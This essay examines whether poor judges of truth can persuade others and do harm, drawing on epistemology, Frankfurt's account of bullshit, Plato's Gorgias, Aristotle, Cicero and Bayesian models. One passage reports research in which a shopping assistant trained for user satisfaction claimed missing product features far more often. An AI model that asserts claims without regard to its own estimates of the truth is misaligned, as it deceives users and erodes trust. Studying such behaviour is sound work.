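# Can a poor judge of truth convince others of falsehoods and do serious harm?

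## Judging truth and persuading others are separate abilities

Judging what is true and persuading other people are different abilities, and someone may have one without the other. A salesman who knows no medicine may sell a tonic to a patient whom a good diagnostician couldn't talk into treatment. Plato raised this worry when he had an orator beat a doctor in front of an audience ignorant of medicine. The question is whether a person, institution or machine that is bad at telling true from false can still convince many others and cause serious harm. A speaker who judges the facts well but uses practical skill for bad ends raises much the same problem.

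The provisional answer is yes, mainly where listeners get no independent evidence of whether the speaker's claims were correct. The harm grows with the size of the audience and how serious the mistake is. This answer would be undercut if true claims persuaded so much better than false ones that a poor judge of truth could never gain a following, or if audiences dropped advisers soon after their first bad mistakes.

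### Tracking, reliability and calibration

In 1981, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires a belief to track the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his two conditions with an example of each failing. The first, variance, requires that a person would not believe the claim if it were false. Smith reads tea leaves and concludes that the cat is on the mat. She is right, but she would have concluded the same if the cat had been in the garden. The second, adherence, requires that the person would believe the claim if it were true. Jones thinks it is Friday whenever Johnson wears a green shirt, so when Johnson wears red on a Friday, Jones doesn't realize what day it is.

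A good judge of truth must both recognize true claims and reject false ones. A pharmacist who believes that every new drug works will never overlook a good one, but won't catch the useless ones.

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, rewrote the two conditions as probabilities. If $b(p)$ stands for believing the claim $p$, a person tracks $p$ when

$$P(\text{not-}b(p) \mid \text{not-}p) > s \quad \text{and} \quad P(b(p) \mid p) > t.$$

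The thresholds $s$ and $t$ depend on how bad a false positive and a false negative would be for the evaluator. Someone who dreads quack cures will set $s$ high, while someone who dreads missing an epidemic will set $t$ high. Using probabilities also gives far-fetched possibilities little weight. In Roush's example, a person looking at a tree should stop believing it is there if landscapers haul it away, but the person can still know it is there despite the remote chance of a cosmic ray that vaporizes the tree and looks just like it.

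A source's reliability is the share of its claims in a given domain that are true. Reliability is simpler than tracking and easier to measure, but a source can be reliable without tracking the truth. Someone who announces every morning that no earthquake will hit the city that day will be right nearly every day, but will make the same announcement on the day of the earthquake. A short record can also be misleading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary man, blind from birth, who gains perfect sight through surgery, mistakes a stuffed cat for a real one and dies of fright. His perfect eyesight produced only one belief, and it was false. Reliability therefore has to mean something like how often a source is right over a long run of realistic cases, and philosophers have not agreed on how to define that precisely.

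By the standard definition, a person is well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of their answers that are correct equals the probability they assigned to them (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Suppose two forecasters are each right only six times in ten. One calls every prediction "60% likely" and the other calls every prediction "certain". They are equally accurate, but only the first is well calibrated. The second is more worrying as a persuader, because listeners tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge (psychologists call this the confidence heuristic).

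All three measures are relative to a domain. Bookmakers are well calibrated about horse races, but that is little evidence of how well they judge claims about vaccines. Even a single ability varies with conditions, as vision is much less reliable in the dark than in good light. How finely to divide domains is an unresolved difficulty for theories of knowledge, known as the generality problem. It matters in practice because a speaker with an excellent record in one field may be a poor judge in a related one, and an audience that draws the domain too broadly will not notice.

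### Persuasion as a change in belief

Persuasion here means any change in a listener's belief caused by a message, whether through evidence, charm, repetition or apparent authority. Textbook definitions often also require that the persuader intend the change and that the listener be free to refuse it. The broader definition suits this question better because an error spreads just as well when the speaker doesn't intend to persuade anyone.

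Economists usually measure behaviour instead of belief. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, compared studies by their persuasion rate, which is the percentage of recipients who change their behaviour, not counting those who already agreed with the message. This exclusion matters because a speaker is not to blame for mistaken beliefs the audience already held. However, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual way of calculating the rate often overstates the real effect, which is the chance that someone who would not have acted without the message acts after hearing it.

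Ordinary people are moderately good at persuading others. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025) describes research in which participants read a randomly chosen argument against their own opinion on an issue, written by another participant. Of more than 9,000 such attempts at persuasion, about 30% succeeded. About 11% backfired, a figure the researchers could not distinguish from measurement error.

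### Four kinds of persuader

Suppose four sellers each tell a woman with arthritis that a herbal extract will let her stop taking her medication, and the claim is false.

One seller sincerely believes the false claim because they cannot tell a remedy that works from one that does not. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to another person with the intention that the other person believe it. By this definition, a man who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if the enemy has none.

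Another seller could find out whether the extract works but has never bothered, because sales do not depend on whether it works. This seller is a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. The failing starts as a moral one, a lack of care about the truth, but it soon stops being only moral.

A liar who knows that the extract is useless but says it works has judged the facts correctly and acted immorally.

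The last seller also judges the facts well but has bad aims, say to drain the woman's savings. A seller like this can lie to her, but can often mislead her without lying. "Many of my customers tell me they feel better" may be true. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. People can also lie with good aims, as when someone lies to the Gestapo about where a Jewish family is hiding.

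The patient hears the same sentence from all four sellers and cannot tell from it which one she is dealing with. Even if she knew that a seller was sincere, she would not know whether the claim was true. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) combines sincerity and truth to get four kinds of statement, including an honest falsehood and a dishonest truth. A liar with bad information can tell a dishonest truth and end up helping the people he meant to deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall*, a prisoner trying to mislead his interrogators tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him.

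The main difference between the kinds is what would stop them. Better information should correct the honest believer. It does nothing to change the bullshitter, who was not relying on information anyway, and it may make the liar more effective.

### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, argued that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". He developed the idea from an anecdote in which Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt found the reaction absurdly intolerant but instructive. Pascal was not lying. Wittgenstein objected because he thought she was not even trying to get the description right, not because she had made a mistake.

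Frankfurt argued that a liar must think they know the truth to invent a lie, and must fit the falsehood in among the surrounding facts to make it effective. A bullshitter does not have these constraints and can fake the context too. Bullshit can also be true. Frankfurt compared it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is objectionable because of how it was made. Listeners think the bullshitter is giving them a report, and the bullshitter hides that they are choosing their words for some other purpose.

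Frankfurt concluded that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", partly because people who keep asserting whatever suits them may lose the habit of attending to the facts and so become worse at judging what is true. He also thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to talk about more than they know, as people in public life normally do.

*Chatbot apologies* (2025) notes that the philosopher G. A. Cohen defined bullshit by the content of what someone says. Frankfurt's definition, which is based on the speaker's attitude, is more useful for the question of harm because it identifies a cause of false claims that honesty tests and knowledge tests would both miss.

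It is also a version that researchers can measure, at least in machines. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took the probability $p$ that a language model assigned to a statement and compared it with the model's explicit claim $y$, coded 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A sincere speaker has a correlation near +1 and a consistent liar one near −1, so both score close to 0. A speaker whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores close to 1. The index ignores whether the beliefs are correct, so an honest fool scores as well as an honest expert.

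The same researchers then examined a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying users. When the assistant had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% after. When it had no information either way, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly left the model's estimates of the truth unchanged but made its claims depend less on them. Those estimates were only probabilities read off multiple-choice answers, and the model is old and small, but this is still a fairly clear example of a model keeping its ability to judge the truth while becoming less likely to report it.

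Not caring about the truth does not seem to save effort. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked three families of AI model to play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter. The models produced more reasoning text as bullshitters than as truth-tellers, and usually about as much as they did as liars, though the researchers had expected the bullshitter role to need the least. Role-play on request is very different from real carelessness, but Frankfurt had also warned that being unconstrained by the facts need not make the bullshitter's task easier.

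His larger claim, that bullshit does more damage than lies, has some support from psychology. John Petrocelli and two colleagues had students read trivia statements, some of them repeated, and told some students only afterwards that the writer had been lying or had ignored the truth. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* that students believed the repeated falsehoods less when told the writer had lied, but kept believing them when told the writer had ignored the truth. Petrocelli cautions that the study tests the effect of a label, and on only one kind of error.

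### Counting the harm

A simple product gives the expected harm from a false claim:

$$H = N \times f \times a \times d \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of people the speaker reaches, $f$ the chance that the claim is false, $a$ the chance that a listener accepts a false claim, $d$ the chance that a listener who accepts it acts on it, and $L$ the average loss per act. Poor judgement raises $f$ and persuasive skill raises $a$. Because the factors multiply, a very poor judge whom nobody believes does no harm by this route, while a small error rate can cause great harm if the audience is large enough. The loss may fall on someone who never heard the claim, such as the child of a parent who did. For paltering, $f$ must be the chance that the listener ends up with a false belief, since every sentence may be true.

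Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did a real calculation of this type in 2024, for posts about Covid-19 vaccines on Facebook. They defined a post's impact by combining exposure with persuasive influence, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. The calculation covered 13,206 links and about 233 million American users. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen (2025) estimated that sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged had 46 times the effect of flagged ones. Flagged posts did more damage per view, but few people saw them. A single Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died after vaccination reached more than 50 million users and drew over six times the views of all the flagged posts together, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts*. The estimate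 covers people's intention to get vaccinated, but not the last two factors, action and loss.

In an invented example, two advisers each speak to 1,000 listeners, and each listener hears one claim. Adviser A is right 90% of the time and convinces 20% of listeners. Adviser B is right 60% of the time and convinces 80%. We assume for now that true and false claims are equally convincing.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
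|---|---|---|
| True claims made | 900 | 600 |
| False claims made | 100 | 400 |
| Listeners convinced | 20% | 80% |
| True beliefs left behind | 180 | 480 |
| False beliefs left behind | 20 | 320 |

B leaves sixteen times as many false beliefs as A but also 300 more true ones, so B is not necessarily the more harmful adviser. That depends on how much harm a false belief does compared with the good a true one does. If the harm equals the good, A and B do the same net good. If the harm is smaller, as with restaurant tips, B does more good. If the harm is three times the good, which seems modest for advice about stopping medication, A produces a net gain of 120 units and B a net loss of 480. B becomes worse than no adviser once the harm is more than one and a half times the good, and A only once it is more than nine times. Roush's thresholds work the same way, since how good a judge has to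 be depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

B's 80% persuasion rate is very high. Northwestern University reports 30% for ordinary arguments. At that rate, B would leave people with 180 true beliefs, the same as A, but 120 false ones, compared with A's 20. An adviser with B's judgement and ordinary persuasive skill is therefore worse than A, however harmful the errors are. Only unusual persuasive skill could make B more useful than A, and that skill also increases the number of false beliefs.

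The result also depends on the assumption that true and false claims are equally convincing. If both advisers' false claims convinced only half as many listeners as their true ones, B would leave 160 false beliefs instead of 320, and A would leave 10. B would then do more net good than A as long as a false belief did less than twice as much harm as a true one did good.

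## Philosophical arguments about skill without knowledge or goodness

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about people like the hypothetical Adviser B, who is wrong four times in ten and still convinces most listeners. In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates questions Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, and then Polus, a younger admirer. Socrates argues first that a persuader can convince people without knowing the subject, and later that such a persuader has no real power. His first argument is much stronger than his second.

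### The orator and the doctor

Gorgias boasts that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them when his brother couldn't. He also boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before a public assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would choose the orator. Gorgias persuaded the patients to accept treatment that a doctor had already decided they needed, but the assembly would be choosing a physician who had skill in persuasion instead of medical knowledge.

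Socrates gets Gorgias to agree to a series of points:

1. Both teaching and mere persuasion leave a person convinced.
2. A belief can be true or false, but there is no such thing as false knowledge, so believing and knowing are different.
3. An orator can't teach a large crowd about weighty matters in a short time, so what the crowd gets from a speech is belief without knowledge.
4. The orator is more convincing than the doctor only to a crowd, meaning people ignorant of medicine. Those who know medicine would not prefer the orator.
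5. The orator doesn't know medicine either. So a person who does not know will be more convincing, to others who do not know, than a person who does.

Socrates then extends this to every other subject, saying that orators never need to know the facts, only some device for convincing the ignorant that they know more than the experts. Gorgias is unembarrassed and asks whether it isn't very convenient to match the professionals after learning a single art.

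The argument relies mainly on the admission about ignorant audiences, which makes the orator's advantage depend on who is listening. "Ignorant" here means lacking knowledge of the subject, so a room full of shipbuilders is ignorant of medicine. They can't check what either speaker tells them about the body, so they can only go by how the two men talk. The argument has a gap, though, because Socrates never shows that orators persuade such audiences better than doctors do. He takes that claim from Gorgias's boast and works out what follows.

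Socrates also catches Gorgias in a contradiction about justice. Gorgias had compared rhetoric to boxing, saying that if a trained boxer hits his father, people should blame the boxer and not the trainer. But when Socrates asks whether students of rhetoric must know right from wrong, Gorgias says he will teach them if they don't. Socrates replies that a person who has learnt building is a builder, so a person who has learnt justice is just, and a just person never wishes to act unjustly. No orator could then misuse the skill, which contradicts the boxing comparison. Polus protests that Gorgias was only ashamed to say he doesn't teach justice, which seems fair. The contradiction depends on the premise that whoever knows what is just will do it, and anyone who has knowingly cheated is a counterexample.

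Socrates' own view is that rhetoric is a knack for giving pleasure, not an art. Someone who practices an art such as medicine can explain the nature of what they apply and why it works, while someone with only a knack can't. He compares the orator to a cook who pretends to know which foods are healthy. If the cook and a doctor competed before an audience of children, he says, "the doctor would starve to death". He concludes that rhetoric is to justice as cookery is to medicine.

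The cook is a good example because cooks learn every day what children like and get better at supplying it, without learning anything about nutrition. But Socrates goes too far in denying that there is anything to explain. Aristotle pointed out that some speakers succeed through practice and others spontaneously, that we can ask why, and that the purpose of an art is to answer such questions. An orator who cannot explain medicine could still give a good explanation of persuasion.

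### Whether a harmful persuader has real power

Polus objects that orators, like tyrants, put to death, rob and banish anyone they please. Plato has Socrates answer that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in their cities. Socrates starts from Polus's own view that power is good for the person who has it. He argues that people usually act for the sake of a further goal, which they want because they think it good. A patient who takes nasty medicine wants to get well, not the medicine itself. If a tyrant has a rival killed because he expects to benefit, but ends up worse off, he has done what he thought fit without getting what he wanted. Socrates concludes that if power is good for the person who has it, doing as one thinks fit without understanding cannot be power.

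Socrates also holds that doing wrong is the greatest evil, worse than suffering it, and that a wrongdoer who escapes punishment is worse off than one who is punished. Polus brings up Archelaus, who murdered his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother and became ruler of Macedonia. Socrates replies that if Archelaus is unjust, he is wretched.

Even if every step of this argument is right, it shows only what is good for Archelaus. He still harmed other people by killing the uncle, the cousin and the boy. Socrates's own example also includes harm to others. Plato has him imagine hiding a dagger under his arm in a crowded market and boasting that anyone he chooses will die on the spot. Socrates adds that anyone could also burn down the dockyards and the warships by such methods. He denies that this is great power, but he doesn't deny that the bystander would die or the ships burn. When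 Polus says that the victim of an unjust execution is surely pitiable, Socrates answers only that the victim is less pitiable than the killer.

Socrates' reply would still matter if it gave the persuader a reason to stop, but it can't restrain the tyrant, who on Socrates' account doesn't know he is harming himself. For the question of harm, power has to mean what Polus meant by it, the ability to have people killed or exiled.

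### Whether truth has a natural advantage

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives a more promising reason for optimism. He held that people have a sufficient instinct for truth and usually arrive at it, and that true things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". If so, Gorgias's orator is at a disadvantage whenever the doctor is right.

Aristotle thought truth has an advantage in argument. He concluded that when a court decides wrongly, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly, and that honest people should therefore study rhetoric. That advice makes sense only if skill can outweigh truth's advantage. So he and Gorgias don't really disagree, because Aristotle's claim concerns speakers of similar ability, while Gorgias imagined a trained orator against a doctor with no training in speech. Only experiments can settle how large truth's advantage is.

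Aristotle also listed circumstances that seem likely to reduce truth's advantage in persuasion. Some audiences can't be instructed, so even the most exact knowledge won't convince them. Many listeners can't follow a long chain of reasoning. Jurors, who are deciding other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". He thought an assembly was safer, because its members are deciding about their own vital interests. That is doubtful in Gorgias's contest, because citizens' vital interest in choosing a good physician doesn't help them to recognise one.

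The *Rhetoric* describes three means of persuasion that a speaker can create: the impression of good character, emotion in the listeners, and proof or apparent proof. Aristotle called character almost the most effective, and thought people relied on it most where certainty is impossible and opinions differ. He wanted speakers to establish it through what they say in the speech rather than rely on their existing reputation. On this account, a stranger with no record of being right can become credible through a single speech.

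### Skill in the service of bad ends

Aristotle accepted that an unjust speaker might do great harm, but replied that the same is true of every good thing except virtue, and above all of the most useful things, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. Gorgias made the same point with his example of the boxer. This is a sensible defence of teaching rhetoric, but it also implies that the more useful a skill is, the more damage its misuse can do.

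Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* defines cleverness as the ability to find and carry out the means to whatever goal a person has. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but "if the end be base, the power is the power of the villain". Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and moral virtue, because reasoning about what to do begins from some view of what is good, and vice distorts that view. Aristotle's villain is therefore mistaken, but maybe only about which goals are worth having. He is dangerous because his reasoning from the goal to the means can be faultless.

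Aristotle also saw the opposite danger, that people can have good natural dispositions without the reason to guide them. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares them to a strong body without sight, which may stumble badly. A kind and energetic person who urges useless remedies on the neighbours is an example.

Kant generalised the point about bad aims in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (better known as the *Groundwork*), arguing that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Intelligence, courage and perseverance can become harmful when the will that uses them is bad. So can self-control and calm deliberation, which ancient writers had praised without reservation. Kant wrote that a villain's coolness makes him "far more dangerous" and also more abominable in our eyes. He was mainly interested in moral worth and gave no evidence about danger, but the claim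 is plausible, because a fraudster who stays calm can keep his story straight under questioning and wait for the right moment.

Both philosophers were describing someone who sees the facts well but wants the wrong things. The Roman orator Cicero, in *On Invention*, worried about speakers who lack wisdom, by which he meant both understanding and a sense of duty. He thought very eloquent men had caused a good share of the disasters of Rome and other states. He concluded that wisdom without eloquence does states little good, while eloquence without wisdom is often very harmful to them and never helps. "Never" is too strong, because Gorgias knew no medicine and yet, if his story is true, persuaded some sick people to accept treatment they needed.

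Cicero offered an account of how such speakers reach power. He supposed that at first the ablest men ran the state and left private lawsuits to lesser ones. People often lied in these lawsuits, and constant practice at arguing made them bold. A man who had studied only speaking often appeared equal or even superior to better-informed opponents, and the crowd decided that he was fit to govern. Disasters followed, and public speaking fell into such disrepute that the most capable people withdrew into quiet studies, just when the state needed them to stay and resist.

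Cicero offered this as a probable guess, not as history, but each step is believable. Together the steps explain how a poor judge of public affairs could rise through his skill at speaking. The crowd sees him win arguments about debts and boundaries and concludes that he can be trusted on war and taxes. Each capable person who leaves public life in disgust makes it easier for the next such speaker to rise. Cicero's remedy, like Aristotle's, was for good people to work harder at speaking.

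### Intellectual vices that bring success

Quassim Cassam, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, has given the fullest modern account of the failings involved, which he calls intellectual vices. In her review of his 2019 book, *Vices of the Mind*, Alessandra Tanesini calls it the first monograph devoted entirely to them. Cassam's article *Politicians, Boris Johnson and Intellectual Vices*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, defines them as character traits, attitudes or ways of thinking that harm us as knowers and for which others can fairly blame or criticise us. His examples include arrogance, closed-mindedness, overconfidence and wishful thinking.

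The definition concerns success at gaining knowledge, not worldly success, so a trait that wrecks a person's ability to find things out can count as a vice even if it makes that person's career. Cassam's example of epistemic insouciance shows how this might happen. He describes it as a casual indifference to whether one's claims have any basis in evidence, and regards it as the main source of bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. He recalls that Donald Trump, while president, made claims about the American trade deficit to the Canadian prime minister and afterwards boasted that he had no idea whether they were correct. The habit had not kept Trump out of office.

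Cassam did not explain every false political statement this way. A politician who tells each audience what it wants to hear may be a cynic. The cynic doesn't care whether a statement about trade is true, but does respect the truth that pleasing people is a good way to win their support. Cassam thought we often can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of person a politician is, because that depends on what the politician really believes.

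Some of these failings are also what Cassam calls stealthy vices, which tend to stop the people who have them from noticing them, according to a review of the book in the New Statesman (2019). A closed-minded person, for example, would need a fairly open mind to realise that they were closed-minded. The reviewer added that Donald Rumsfeld and Dick Cheney, leading figures in the Iraq war, didn't seem distressed by their intellectual vices. That is an outsider's impression, but if it is right, nothing in their own experience was pushing them to change.

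Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, disputed Cassam's definition. He argued that some intellectual vices can be present without getting in the way of knowledge, and that some immature traits get in the way without deserving blame. He thinks a theory based on people's motives handles both cases better. This disagreement about what makes a trait a vice makes little difference to the listener. A woman who stops her arthritis medication on bad advice suffers the same harm whether or not the adviser had poor motives.

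### Whether a really poor reasoner would fail

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, denied that a person of bad character could be highly eloquent. His *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation) adopts Cato's definition of the orator as "a good man, skilled in speaking" and adds that only a good man can be an orator. He argued that people who choose vice over virtue are fools, since they expose themselves to the law and to their own consciences, and that a fool will never become an orator. He also argued that greed and envy leave the mind no room for study, that listeners disbelieve a known rogue even when he is telling the truth, and that insincerity always shows, however hard speakers try to hide it.

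Part of this is only a decision about how to use the word "orator". Quintilian said that even if someone did find a bad man with the highest eloquence, he would still refuse to call him an orator, but the man could speak all the same. In an earlier book of the same work, Quintilian admitted he would not want a bad man to be an orator even if it were possible. He also called the power of speech an evil when evil men have it, so he evidently thought that some do. The claim about insincerity also doesn't cover a seller who honestly believes in a useless herbal extract, since he has no insincerity to betray.

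A better objection concerns competence rather than morality. Doing anything on a large scale requires many true beliefs. A man selling a fake cure has to know where sick people gather, what they fear, how much they can pay, what the authorities will tolerate and how to get the bottles delivered. If most of his beliefs were false, he could not find buyers or supply them. So anyone who does serious harm must judge the truth rather well.

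This is correct about a person who is wrong about everything, but hardly anyone is. People can be competent in one area and not in another. The man with the fake cure can be hopeless about medicine but excellent at understanding the customers he has to persuade. Aristotle says a speaker must be able to reason logically, understand human character and understand the emotions, and he doesn't list knowledge of medicine. He also remarked that the more correctly speakers handle a particular subject, the further they move from pure rhetoric. Plato's Socrates despised orators but still credited them with a natural bent for dealing cleverly with people.

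Reading an audience is also easy to learn, because the audience's reaction shows the speaker's mistakes at once. Suppose the seller tries a cautious pitch on 100 customers and 10 buy, then tries a bold one, promising a cure, on another 100 and 25 buy. If the two pitches were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In a week he has learned something true and profitable about his customers. Finding out whether the tonic works is far harder. Arthritis pain comes and goes, and people tend to buy remedies when it is at its worst, so many of them would have improved anyway. He would have to follow up his customers and compare them with similar people who took nothing, and he has no financial reason to do that. After ten years in the trade, he could be a superb salesman who knows no more about arthritis than on his first day.

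Aristotle would have expected skill at judging truth and skill at persuasion to go together to some extent. He thought the same faculty grasps what is true and what merely resembles the truth, so good judges of one should be good judges of the other. That may well hold on average, but there are exceptions. If Cicero was right about how crowds choose their leaders, these exceptions are the people most likely to address a large audience.

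The seller can also rely on other people for the other skills he needs. An accountant can keep the books and a driver can deliver the bottles without believing in the tonic. Most importantly, the seller doesn't have to plan the harm. Someone who sets out to poison a rival must be right about poisons, but someone who persuades patients to give up an effective drug can be wrong about everything medical, because the untreated disease will injure them.

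The objection still holds where a plan depends on facts that the persuader gets wrong. A would-be poisoner who thinks a harmless herb is deadly will fail even if he persuades his victim to drink it. The objection also holds to some extent for anyone who needs the same listeners to trust him again. Kant observed that even a cunning person can't easily foresee the consequences of a false promise, and that losing others' trust may do him more harm than the trouble he wanted to avoid. But he granted that a false promise may often still benefit the person who makes it. Listeners also can't withdraw their trust unless they find out they were deceived.

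Failure can also do harm, because a poor judge's mistakes protect other people only if they come to light before anyone acts on them. In a 2019 interview on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, Cassam discussed the American preparations for the invasion of Iraq, leaving aside whether the invasion was right. In his view, senior officials assumed that they knew best and didn't have to listen to the military planners, and this arrogance and overconfidence led to disaster. He acknowledged that other people explain it differently. If he is right, the case fits the objection, since winning the argument in Washington did not make the plan work in Iraq. But the plan failed only after the officials had put it into effect, and its failure was a large part of the harm.

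Discussing public works with Gorgias, Socrates said that a city building walls or harbours takes advice from master builders, not orators. Gorgias answered that Athens owed its dockyards and walls to the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians. Both could be right, since the politicians persuaded the city to build and the builders knew how to do it. If Pericles knew nothing about masonry, that did no damage, because people who understood masonry built the wall. But when a persuasive stranger convinces a patient at home to stop taking her pills, she can act on the advice without any expert being involved.

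## Formal models of how reasonable listeners are misled

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models in which listeners reason sensibly from what they know and still become confident of something false. A patient who stops taking her pills on a stranger's advice, for example, may be neither gullible nor careless. Listeners miss something different in each model, so a remedy that works in one may not work in another.

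### Misjudged reliability

Suppose a woman has no idea whether a herbal extract works, so she gives it a 50% chance. She thinks the man selling it is right about such things 80% of the time, and he tells her it works. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new probability:

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{he says so}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

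Her arithmetic is correct, but her estimate of the seller's reliability may be wrong. If he is right only 40% of the time, over many claims like this one she will be 80% sure each time and wrong 60% of the time. On yes-or-no questions she would do better to believe the opposite of whatever he told her.

Her earlier opinions give her some protection. The seller's word multiplies the odds she gives a claim by 0.8/0.2, or four, so a claim she thought 10% likely rises to 31% and she still doubts it. Agreement between speakers can remove that protection. If a second seller whom she trusts equally also recommends the herbal extract, her confidence in it would rise from 80% to 94%, which is right if he reached his view independently. If he only read the first seller's leaflet, she has learned nothing and should have stayed at 80%.

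She can also revise her opinion of the seller. A common way to model this is to give her a Beta(8,2) distribution for his reliability, which treats her as if she had already seen him be right eight times and wrong twice. After she has checked some of his claims, her estimate is

$$\frac{8 + \text{number correct}}{10 + \text{number checked}}.$$

Six errors in a row bring her estimate of his accuracy down from 80% to 8/16, or 50%. But a man who is right 40% of the time rarely makes six errors in a row, and each correct claim raises her estimate again. On average she would have to check 30 claims, 12 right and 18 wrong, to get down to 50%. If she finds out the truth about only one claim in ten, he can make 300 claims before then. Had she started from a longer record with the same accuracy, 80 correct claims and 20 wrong ones, it would take 60 errors in a row to bring her to 50%.

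With no feedback, her estimate stays at 80% however often he is wrong. This is true only if she thought each claim was as likely to be true as false before he made it. If he keeps saying things she finds far-fetched, she has some reason to trust him less without checking anything, but she would then also trust an expert less for telling her a surprising truth.

### Selection by assent

The tonic seller tried a cautious pitch and a bold one, and learned which sold better. This process can be called selection by assent. It does not require a plan to deceive, and it favours whatever makes people agree, which depends only partly on whether a claim is true.

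Suppose a modest, false argument for the extract convinces 40% of customers. Being true adds 10 percentage points and being bold adds 20. The extract gives mild relief and cures nothing, so the true argument is modest and convinces 50%, while the promise of a cure is bold and false and convinces 60%. At first 90% of the arguments that sellers use are true. Every month, they use each argument more or less often in proportion to how well it did. The odds of a false argument against a true one then grow by a factor of 60/50, or 1.2, each month:

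| Months of selection | Share of arguments that are false |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 20 | 81% |

Truth made arguments more convincing throughout, as Aristotle thought, but boldness helped more. Stronger selection only makes false arguments take over faster. If sellers responded to the square of each argument's success rate, false arguments would make up half the total after six months instead of twelve.

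This result depends on a conflict between truth and boldness. An argument that was both true and bold would convince 70% of customers and eventually drive out the other two. Selecting arguments by how many people they convince is therefore most dangerous where the truth is dull or complicated, or where the claim people most want to hear is false. It may even spread the truth where an honest speaker can also be exciting.

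*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a related process that Bennett Holman and Bruner had named industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes. The paper's example is a class of heart drugs. Some researchers measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found them highly successful, but later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased the number of deaths. Industry had funded the first type of study, so the misleading method spread without any scientist having to fake a result or change their mind. Approval from an audience can have the same selecting effect as funding, as when developers train an AI model to give answers that users like.

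### Explanations that fit too well

Some persuaders offer no new facts. An estate agent who tells buyers that houses in the area are expensive because of the schools is explaining prices they can already see. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, modelled this kind of persuasion. Their listener starts with a default explanation $d$ and adopts the speaker's explanation $m$ if it makes the known data at least as likely:

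$$P(\text{data} \mid m) \geq P(\text{data} \mid d)$$

The rule takes no account of how plausible the new explanation was to begin with. Suppose a coin lands heads three times and then tails three times. A fair coin produces exactly that sequence with probability $(1/2)^6$, or 1/64. Someone now suggests that a cheat had rigged the coin for heads and, after the third toss, swapped it for one rigged for tails. If that were so, the sequence was certain, and its likelihood is 1. A listener who gave this story a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise thought the coin was fair, would end at

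$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 1/64} \approx 6\%.$$

A listener who judges by fit alone accepts the story. But its perfect fit is weak evidence, because its author had already seen the tosses and could have invented a story that fit any of the other 63 sequences equally well. A Bayesian listener would find the story more likely than not only if they gave it a prior probability of more than 1 in 65.

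Schwartzstein and Sunderam give a more realistic example. An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, every company had the same chance of success, and an investor who began with no idea what that chance was should now estimate it at 57%. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The record has a likelihood of 8.3% under the persuader's explanation and 1.7% under the true one, so an investor who chooses the explanation that fits best will reject the true one.

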